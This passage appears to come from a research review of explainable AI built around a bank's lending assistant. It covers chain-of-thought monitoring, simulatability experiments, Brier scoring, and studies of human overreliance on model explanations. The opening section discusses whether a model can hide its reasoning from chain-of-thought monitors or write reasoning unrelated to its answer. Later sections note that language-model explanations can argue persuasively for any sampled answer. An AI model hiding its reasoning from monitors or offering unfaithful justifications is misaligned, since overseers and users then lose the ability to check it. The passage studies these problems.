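A checker can learn more from a model's reasoning text when the model needs that text to do the task. Macar and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues for the view that a model must write out its goals and intermediate conclusions when a problem is too complex to solve in a single pass through the network. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought generally did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and that they improved as the chains grew longer. OpenAI also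 found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text.

On easy tasks, the reasoning a model writes can be irrelevant to its answer. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so the text is optional on a growing range of tasks. Choosing between "approve", "refer" and "decline" on a short form may well be one of them. The bank can test this by running the assistant with its reasoning switched off, if the supplier allows it. If the answers still split 60/30/10, the assistant doesn't need the text to produce that split, and the bank has little ground for presenting the text as the reason for a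 decision.

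## Experiments on whether explanations let people predict a system

An underwriter who reads the assistant's reasons every day may feel that she knows how it works. A simple way to check is to ask her what it will do next. If she has learned something about it, she should predict its answers better than somebody who never saw the reasons. This is the main behavioural test of understanding, and researchers call the ability to predict a system simulatability. The test needs a reader, unlike a faithfulness test, and it measures her predictions instead of asking her how well she understands the system, as a questionnaire would.

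### Predicting a new case and a changed one

In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a new input. For example, the underwriter studies some applications along with the assistant's answers and explanations, then predicts the assistant's answer to a new one. If the researcher also shows her the explanation for the new application, it may reveal the answer. An explanation such as "The missed payments are too serious to overlook" strongly suggests a rejection.

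In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees one application with the system's answer and explanation, then predicts the answer after a change to the application, such as a lower income. An explanation that only justifies the original answer won't help her much. "Counterfactual" has a looser meaning here than in the discussion of replays, because researchers normally run the system afresh on the changed input, which in Pearl's terms is an intervention.

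Many studies ask people to rate their understanding or confidence instead of testing their predictions, but ratings can rise even when predictions barely improve. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

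### Scoring a prediction when the answer is a draw

A person who knows the 60/30/10 split exactly can predict at most 60% of runs correctly, the same as someone who wrongly believes that the assistant always approves this application. Counting correct predictions therefore can't distinguish the two. It can even rank the informed person lower, because she would be right only 46% of the time if she varied her guesses to match the split.

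If the researcher asks for the split itself, the Brier score can measure how good each forecast is:

B = Σ [f(y) − o(y)]²

Here f(y) is the probability the person gives to answer y, and o(y) is 1 for the answer the system then gives and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If the informed person gives 60% to "approve" and 30% and 10% to the other two answers, and the system answers "approve", she scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

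| Forecast | Score if "approve" | Score if "refer" | Score if "decline" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| 100/0/0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| A third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The averages weight each column by how often that answer occurs, so the first is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54. Someone who has no idea and spreads her forecast evenly scores better on average than someone who is certain of "approve".

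No forecast can average less than 0.54 on this application. The excess over 0.54 is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, which for 100/0/0 is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. An explanation can reduce the 0.26 but not the 0.54, which comes from the randomness of the draw.

The minimum also changes with the input. With the lower stated income, the probabilities are 30/30/40, so the lowest possible average score is 0.66 and the best guess is right only 40% of the time. A person who missed the effect of income and repeated 60/30/10 would average 0.84. A researcher who compared raw scores across applications could conclude that an explanation was worse when the system's output was only more random.

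One run is not enough to compare two people's forecasts, because the person who is certain of "approve" scores better whenever the answer is "approve". If the bank has already run the application 100 times, it can compare each forecast with the frequencies of the answers. It could also ask "Out of 100 runs, how many would end in each answer?", which may be easier for people who aren't used to probabilities.

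### A formula that people can see

The largest of these experiments used a system with no randomness. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants on a model that predicts apartment prices in New York. The model is a linear formula that adds a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

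In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned most of the 1,250 participants to one of four versions of the model. Each version used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all four versions gave the same rounded prices for the ten typical apartments in the main test. Any difference in people's guesses about the model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

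After ten practice apartments, participants guessed the model's prices for new ones. People who saw the two-feature formula came closest, as the researchers had predicted. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than those who saw no formula and had only the practice apartments to go on. The researchers noticed this second result afterwards, so it is weaker evidence, but it appeared again among 750 new participants who saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

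The eight-feature formula is perfectly faithful and only a few lines long, so anyone with a calculator could have used it to get the model's exact price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the amount of detail overwhelmed people. The result supports the objection that length is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to use.

The number of features may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to tell which model is more accurate. Predicting a model is also different from using it to make better decisions, so neither result is enough to decide what a lender should show its underwriters.

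The researchers scored each guess by its distance in dollars from the model's price. This measure works because the model always gives the same apartment the same price. If the model drew its prices from a distribution, the guess with the smallest average distance would be the median, and a person who knew the whole distribution would score no better than one who knew only the median.

### Predicting a language model from its explanations

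Language models give their explanations in sentences, which people have to interpret before they can use them to predict the model's behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people draw the right conclusions from these explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

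In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts and explained their answers. Language models then wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and three paid annotators judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up. Precision, the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Explanations written before the answer did no better overall than those written after it.

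Bad explanations do lower precision, which fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. But no group predicted the answers without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations added. Somebody who knows a lot about Morocco, for example, could predict a well-informed model's answers about it fairly well without them.

The researchers also checked each prediction against a single answer, so some of the misses may be draws that no explanation could have predicted.

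The annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision, although different annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do nothing to help them predict what the model will do.

Hong and Roth made the missing comparison by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations, using seven kinds of follow-up to each of 50 questions. Explanations raised accuracy by at most six percentage points, on follow-ups that added a relevant fact to the original question. On follow-ups written by language models, as in the 2023 study, the change ranged from −2 to +1 points. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so even the largest gain was six more correct answers.

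Participants' notes help to explain the small gains. Participants predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, the explanation gave them no basis for a prediction. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

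The bank could use this to decide what to put in its letters. A reader could predict other cases from "The assistant refers most applicants who have been in their job for less than a year", but not from "Your employment history raised some concerns", even if both were equally true.

### When a language model stands in for the reader

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead. Chen and colleagues tested this substitution using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the factual questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.486, close to the 0.504 between people. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, the figures were 0.296 and 0.265. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 instead of people for that task and found precision between 85.2% and 93.0%. But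 people agreed so little with each other on this task that GPT-4's similar level of agreement with them is weak evidence that it can replace them.

Hong and Roth's results give more reason for doubt. Their model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Explanations also helped the judges far more than they helped people. Average gains were about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, while people gained two points. The judges could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. Hong and Roth write in their summary that explanations consistently help both judges and people, but a two-point gain is weak evidence for the claim about people.

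Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini instead of human participants to predict how three small models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions from each kind of explanation, as a range across the three models.

| What GPT-5-mini read | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
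| Top-ranked sentence from feature attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Top-ranked word from feature attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent version did much worse than a fixed template that quoted the top-ranked sentence. When a language model turns feature scores into readable prose, as in the study of fake reviews, the result may please readers but lose the detail that would let them predict the system.

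GPT-5-mini was also tested on using one model's chain of thought to predict a different model's answers. The Llama model's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about the Llama model.

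For example, a follow-up question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The chain of thought included this discrepancy, and GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer. The same hint would have helped it predict the answer of any model that reads carefully.

The bank could run a similar control by giving some underwriters another model's reasoning about the same file. If they predict the assistant's answers as well as underwriters who see the assistant's own reasoning, then underwriters are learning about the loan from the explanations rather than about the assistant.

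Long answers need a different test, because nobody can guess the exact wording of a summary. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing the model's real output with fakes and asking people to pick it out. If the explanation is that the model always includes the names of people and places, the fakes should leave them out. This suits sampled text well, since any summary the model might have produced can serve as the real one. Limpijankit and colleagues extended counterfactual simulation to generated text in 2025. Mayne and colleagues argued in 2026 that models' own explanations do help to predict them, so it is still an open question whether explanations help.

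### Agents that act over many steps

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take a series of actions by rewarding it for good results. Krajna and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which Puiutta and Veith noted that researchers developing methods to explain such agents often ignore the people who will use the explanations. Predicting an agent's behaviour is harder over many steps. A person who predicts each action with 90% accuracy, and whose errors are independent, would get all of the next ten right only 35% of the time. It usually makes more sense to ask people to predict the agent's next action or a general habit.

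A summary of behaviour shows selected moments from the agent's past to convey such habits. The software might choose situations where the best available action has a much higher expected reward than the worst, since a mistake there would be serious. However, each clip shows only one run. A viewer who sees a robot clear some rubble can't tell whether it does so every time or 70% of the time, or whether the rescue that followed was lucky. The summary would have to show several runs from the same situation, or state the frequencies.

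Reward-based explanations instead give the value that the agent expects from each action. The standard formula is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and r is the immediate reward. The next situation is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes.

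Suppose an agent loses 1 point for clearing a pile of rubble and, half the time, gains 10 points for uncovering a victim. Clearing is then worth 4 points on average, though each attempt yields either 9 or −1. If exploring the next room is worth 3, the explanation for clearing the rubble would be that it is worth more on average. An agent that always takes the most valuable action will clear the rubble every time, while one that samples its action from a softmax at temperature 1 will clear it 73% of the time. So a person who knows only the two values can tell which action is more likely, but not how likely it is.

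Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a decision tree to copy an agent's choices. They add training examples from situations that the tree's own choices lead to, so that its errors don't build up. To explain each action, they give the path through the tree to a language model, which writes the explanation.

The main test is a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the engineer moves east, it could be exploring or heading for rubble. When its decision path checks only whether rooms are unexplored, it is probably exploring and ignoring the rubble. Given the decision path, GPT-4 recognised an exploring agent in 90% of 20 ambiguous cases. Given a record of the agent's past moves instead, it never did, apparently because it assumed that any agent in a rescue would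 go straight for the rubble.

The researchers then tested the explanations on 29 university students. Each student watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The students predicted significantly better after path-based explanations than with no explanation, with explanations based on past moves, or with the path in plain template form. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1 times higher, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would, at these odds, be right 80%, 93% or 95% of the time. The students always predicted without an explanation first, so some of the gain over no explanation may come from having a second look.

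Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between their explanations and a human expert's. But the two led to different results in only 16 pairs of predictions, too few to show that the explanations are equally good.

The students' preferences again differed from their performance. They showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over those based on past moves, although they predicted much better with the path. They also clearly preferred the human expert's explanations to the method's. An earlier paper on the method, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), had reported that participants liked the method's explanations at least as much as the expert's. In interviews for the later study, some students recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might have been true of another agent.

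The students also marked any statements they thought were false or illogical. Their marks weren't significantly related to the actual errors, and those errors didn't significantly reduce the students' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but the evidence is less clear. A false statement raised the odds that a student marked the explanation by an estimated factor of 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, so the students may have been very bad at detecting false statements or fairly good at it. A bank would still be unwise to rely on applicants to notice false statements in its letters.

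The paper defines the agent's rule as a probability for each possible action, but the experiment doesn't test whether people learned those probabilities. The path leads to one action, and the students were right or wrong about which action it was. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Hong and Roth didn't ask their participants for probabilities either, although Hong and Roth's confidence ratings come close. To test understanding of a random agent, a researcher could start it many times from the same position and ask participants how often it would take each action.

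Chance in the environment affects the score less directly. The students predicted the engineer's actions, so they needed to know whether a victim lay under the rubble only if the next action depended on it. An explanation that passed this test could still leave people unable to predict whether the rescue would succeed.

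## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

An underwriter who can predict the assistant's answers doesn't necessarily make better lending decisions. She might know that it refers most applicants with short employment records but not know when to overrule it. Researchers therefore also test decisions directly, by asking participants to judge cases with a known answer, such as whether a past borrower repaid, and counting how many they get right.

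### Separating the explanation from the answer

In the standard experiment, some people decide alone, some see the system's output, and some see the output with an explanation. Suppose underwriters working alone judge 65% of old loans correctly, those who see the output judge 71% correctly, and those who also see an explanation judge 72% correctly. The last group does seven points better than the first, but six of those points come from the output. Only a comparison of the two groups that saw the output isolates the effect of the explanation, because nothing else differs between them.

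If an experiment has no group that sees the system's output without explanations, a bank can still use it to judge whether the whole product is worth buying, but not whether the explanations help.

Average accuracy also does not distinguish overreliance, which is following a system's output when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the system more often increases overreliance and reduces underreliance. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends largely on how often the system is right.

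### A small average gain

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In every study, participants chose between two options, and each took part in only one condition, so nobody carried over what they had learned from another. Haag left out studies in which people predicted the system's answers, since those test simulatability rather than decisions.

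The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with explanation − average score without) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of individual scores. Haag used a version with a small correction for studies with few participants.

| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Output and explanation against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
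| Output and explanation against output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The comparison with no support covers about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with output alone covers about 7,700. The two comparisons draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show exactly how much the output contributes by itself. But most of the gain clearly comes from the output.

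Suppose underwriters' scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is about 1.1 points, or roughly one more correct decision in every hundred. A difference of 0.52 would be about six more. If the scores follow a bell curve and the difference is 0.09, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the output about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

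A small gain could still be worth having, since a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year might welcome 1,000 more correct decisions. But it is less certain that the gain is real. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as researchers not reporting how they assigned participants to groups, or dropping participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The estimated benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk, and excluding the four high-risk studies reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

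Four studies are few, and in the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies showed larger gains instead of smaller ones, so weak methods don't fully explain the results. The result for low-risk studies could also reflect a small benefit, since its interval reaches 0.14. A bank can conclude at most that the average benefit is small and may be zero.

An average could also hide large gains in some studies and large losses in others. Haag estimated that sampling error did not explain about half of the variation between the results. Removing five unusual results reduced that share to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most of the experiments therefore seem consistent with a small effect, although Haag identified the unusual results only after seeing them.

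The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Compared with showing the output alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Haag concludes that the type doesn't systematically affect performance, which goes a little further than the data support. The interval for counterfactual explanations, −0.26 to 0.21, includes both a useful benefit and a harm of similar size.

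*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of nine articles, had similar results. It found that people did better with a system that explained its predictions than with no support, but no better than with the predictions alone. Haag attributes the lack of added benefit from explanations to the small number of articles. The two analyses share some studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

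### Tasks that suit a saliency map

Haag's average covers only people who had to decide cases. Explanations may help people more with other tasks, such as checking the system itself. Müller (2024) compared such tasks in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps. A saliency map is a feature attribution for pictures that highlights the areas that most influenced an image classifier.

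Of the 47 studies that compared giving people maps with giving them no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a harm and 70% no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a study could report more than one result. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, so the percentages can't replace an estimate like Haag's.

Results differed between tasks. Maps helped fairly consistently when people had to find out whether a classifier had learned something it shouldn't have. In two studies, participants who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more willing to recommend a sound one, though they didn't reject the biased one completely.

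Maps rarely helped people classify the pictures themselves. They made no difference for everyday objects, and they made people less accurate on pictures altered to fool the classifier. They also didn't help people estimate ages from photographs of faces. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look. A map can highlight wrinkles, but it doesn't show how many years they should add to the estimate.

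Training was an exception, because people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after each task, so the 0.09 does not cover this use. A bank might therefore get more from explanations when it trains new underwriters, or when an auditor looks for faults in the assistant, than in everyday lending decisions.

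The 2025 journal version of the review emphasises that the results depended strongly on whether the classifier was right. Explanations of correct predictions helped people classify pictures, whereas maps mostly helped people examining the classifier when it was wrong. An underwriter needs help with the assistant's mistakes too, but her task is closer to classifying the pictures.

### When a language model argues for its answer

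Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect people looking up facts. They told 308 participants about an invented AI system called Theta and gave each participant eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and never learned which answers were right.

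The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanations therefore justify an answer rather than record how any system reached it. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
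| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of an earlier group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

When Theta gave no sources, its explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points if it was right and by 4.6 points if it was wrong, and in both cases they made people more confident. Without sources, an explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when Theta was right, and by almost as much when it was wrong. Explanations can therefore stop people from asking a question that would have exposed a mistake.

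People can overrely more on a system and still make better decisions. Theta was right half the time, and on average explanations raised participants' accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because they would reject fewer of its correct answers. Accepting every answer would raise it to 90%. People can make such gains by trusting a good system more, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

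Sources were more useful. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. When Theta was right, participants with both were slightly more accurate than those with sources alone. By these figures, sources alone lead to more correct decisions overall if the system is right less than about 57% of the time, and the combination does better above that.

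Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Participants chose for themselves whether to click, so some of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but links to invented or irrelevant pages could lead to more wrong answers.

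Overreliance was also lower when an explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of ChatGPT's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues didn't assign contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so other features of those questions could account for part of the difference. If the bank edits the assistant's reasons until they read smoothly, it could remove one of the few signs that an answer is wrong.

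### Evidence from medicine

Doctors know far more about their cases than Kim's participants knew about theirs, so they might be better at recognising a bad explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Every clinician saw predictions from both ordinary models and deliberately biased ones. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, which highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

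Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. This difference of about two points between the biased conditions wasn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. Explanations may have slightly reduced the harm from biased predictions, but most of it remained.

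The clinicians judged written cases rather than patients, which probably gave them more time to study the highlights than they would have on a ward. Müller's review reports similar results. In most of its studies of medical images, the latest from 2024, experts did no better with maps than with no explanation. In one study from 2019, explanations helped experts only when the prediction was correct, and could lead them to see disease in normal images.

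Researchers have seldom tested explanations in everyday medical work. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies of real models, most with medically trained participants. They note that most studies tested a prototype at a single point in time. Only 23 measured how well people did the task. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, too few to detect an effect close to the size Haag found.

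About 30 of the studies measured trust, but only two looked at reliance, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define as willingness to hand control to the machine. They counted separately the studies of whether people changed their minds after seeing an explanation. They argue that reliance develops through repeated use, which a single session can't show. An underwriter who reads each explanation carefully on her first day may only glance at them by her third month, and she may also learn which ones to ignore.

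It is also unclear how expertise changes the effect of explanations. One study in the review found that the most experienced users gained most from explanations and the least experienced lost most. Another found no significant difference between groups. So a bank can't assume that explanations will make up for a new underwriter's lack of experience.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

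Some researchers think these disappointing results come from testing the wrong kind of explanation. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify that the answer is correct, so describing how the system reasons isn't enough. They argue that this is why a person and a system rarely achieve complementary performance, in which the two together do better than either would alone.

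On this argument, overreliance can be a sensible response to the effort of checking rather than a sign of laziness. Suppose one in 20 of the assistant's answers is wrong, and an undetected mistake costs the bank as much as 100 minutes of an underwriter's time. If checking always finds the mistake, it saves an average of five minutes per application. When a check takes ten minutes, the underwriter does better to accept the answer. If the assistant writes "two missed payments in March" and she can confirm the claim in two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile.

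*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Following a path already drawn through a large maze is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, which is when they saved the most work. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and on how much money a correct answer earned. These experiments show that explanations can work as intended, at least when anyone can easily see whether the explanation is wrong, as with a path that runs through a wall.

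Kim's results fit the argument too. Links let people check a claim against something outside the model, while explanations alone mostly gave them more text from the same source. Contradictions also fit, since a reader can spot one without leaving the page. But participants averaged 2.1 minutes on tasks where they clicked a link and 1.1 minutes on tasks where they ignored the links, which may be why so few clicked.

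Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Lending is probably one of them. The underwriter can check an applicant's past payments, but she can't confirm that the applicant will fail to repay. A true and easily checked reason can still support a bad decision, and confirming the reason might even make her more confident in that decision.

A bank can still use the argument to decide what the assistant should write. "The stated income is 3,100, but the payslip shows 2,600" is worth including because it points an underwriter to an error she can resolve in seconds, unlike "The overall financial profile raises concerns", which gives her nothing to check.

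Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed the system when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if following the system was reasonable given what the person could have known. If the system is right more often than she is and she cannot check a particular answer, following it is a good strategy even when it is wrong. Experiments that count overreliance are based on outcomes, so they can count a sensible decision as a mistake.

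### From fixed classifiers to sampled text

The experiments that Haag pooled mostly involve ordinary classifiers, which don't sample their answers as the lending assistant does. Some of the findings should still carry over, because an underwriter who sees one answer and one explanation can't tell that the software drew them at random, and so has no reason to react differently. In Kim's experiment, text from a language model increased overreliance much as explanations had in earlier work on other systems, which supports this view.

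The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to language models. A feature attribution sometimes reveals a classifier's mistake, for instance by highlighting the background of a picture instead of the animal. A language model that explains itself can argue for whichever answer it happened to sample, so two underwriters with the same file might read persuasive arguments for different decisions.

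Chance also complicates the measurement of overreliance. If "approve" is the right decision on our application, the assistant is wrong in 40% of runs. A researcher who ran it once and showed everyone the result would be testing reactions to an answer that was right or wrong by chance, and to one particular wording of the reasons. Kim and colleagues avoided the first problem by preparing a right and a wrong answer to each of their 12 questions. But their conclusions about explanations still rest on 24 texts, one per answer, which they lightly edited and showed in the same form to everyone.

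That gives good control over what people read, but it measures reactions only to those texts, not to the full range a model might write. To test its own assistant, a bank could run it afresh for each underwriter on each file and treat both the texts and the underwriters as samples. This would require many more files and runs, especially to detect an effect as small as 0.09. Even an ordinary experiment with two equal groups needs about 1,900 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

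Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which 16 people used ChatGPT freely. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. They later repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. Participants' final answers changed from wrong to right in only three of the 47 repeated tasks, and in two of those three, ChatGPT happened to give the correct answer the second time.

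## Studies of people who are shown varying or uncertain outputs

A person who sees only one answer can't tell that another run might have produced a different one. The bank could show its underwriters the spread of answers instead of giving reasons for one of them. It could print several of the assistant's replies side by side, give a percentage, or have the assistant write how sure it is. Side-by-side replies are samples from the output distribution. A percentage is more ambiguous, because it could mean the share of runs that gave an answer or the chance that the answer is right.

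### Ten answers instead of one

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, either a factual question, a logic puzzle or a request for advice. Participants answered alone and then considered the question again with three displays of GPT-4's output: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. The researchers set the temperature to 1 so that the answers would visibly differ. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

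The displays made no significant difference to any of these ratings, but the experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects. With 19 people who each see every display, an experiment has an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Comparisons between questions are weaker still because only four or five people saw each question, and Swoopes and colleagues describe these comparisons as possibly faulty hints for larger studies.

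The interviews are more informative. Several participants checked the ten answers against each other. One who worked on the logic puzzle said they would have been inclined to trust a single answer, but a bunch of different answers suggested that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Others drew conclusions that the display doesn't support. One participant took varied answers to the factual question as a sign that the system was "really knowledgeable". Another, who saw the same main answer every time, thought the model might be using a reliable database, and a third wouldn't have bothered to check a consistent answer on Google.

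Designers should expect the reactions in these comments, but a sample of 19 is too small to show how common they are. If one person in 19 interprets disagreement as knowledge, the 95% confidence interval for the share in a similar population runs from almost zero to about 26%.

### Passages that contradict each other

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 252 people and a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, or Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

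Contradictory passages lowered the ratings by about 0.16 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues also report that contradictions improved comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations, and some participants said the differences had made them stop and think. The comprehension result is doubtful, because average comprehension was about the same with and without contradictions, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for the share of correct passages and other factors. Passages contradicted each other exactly when that share was a third, a half or two thirds, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of the share. In a separate analysis of people who read three passages, where contradiction and the majority answer could vary independently, the effect on comprehension wasn't significant.

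Whether people kept their first answers is easier to interpret. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's majority answer after first giving a different one. The top row includes people who read only one passage.

| Passages | Person wrong, AI majority right | Person right, AI majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All name the same country | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

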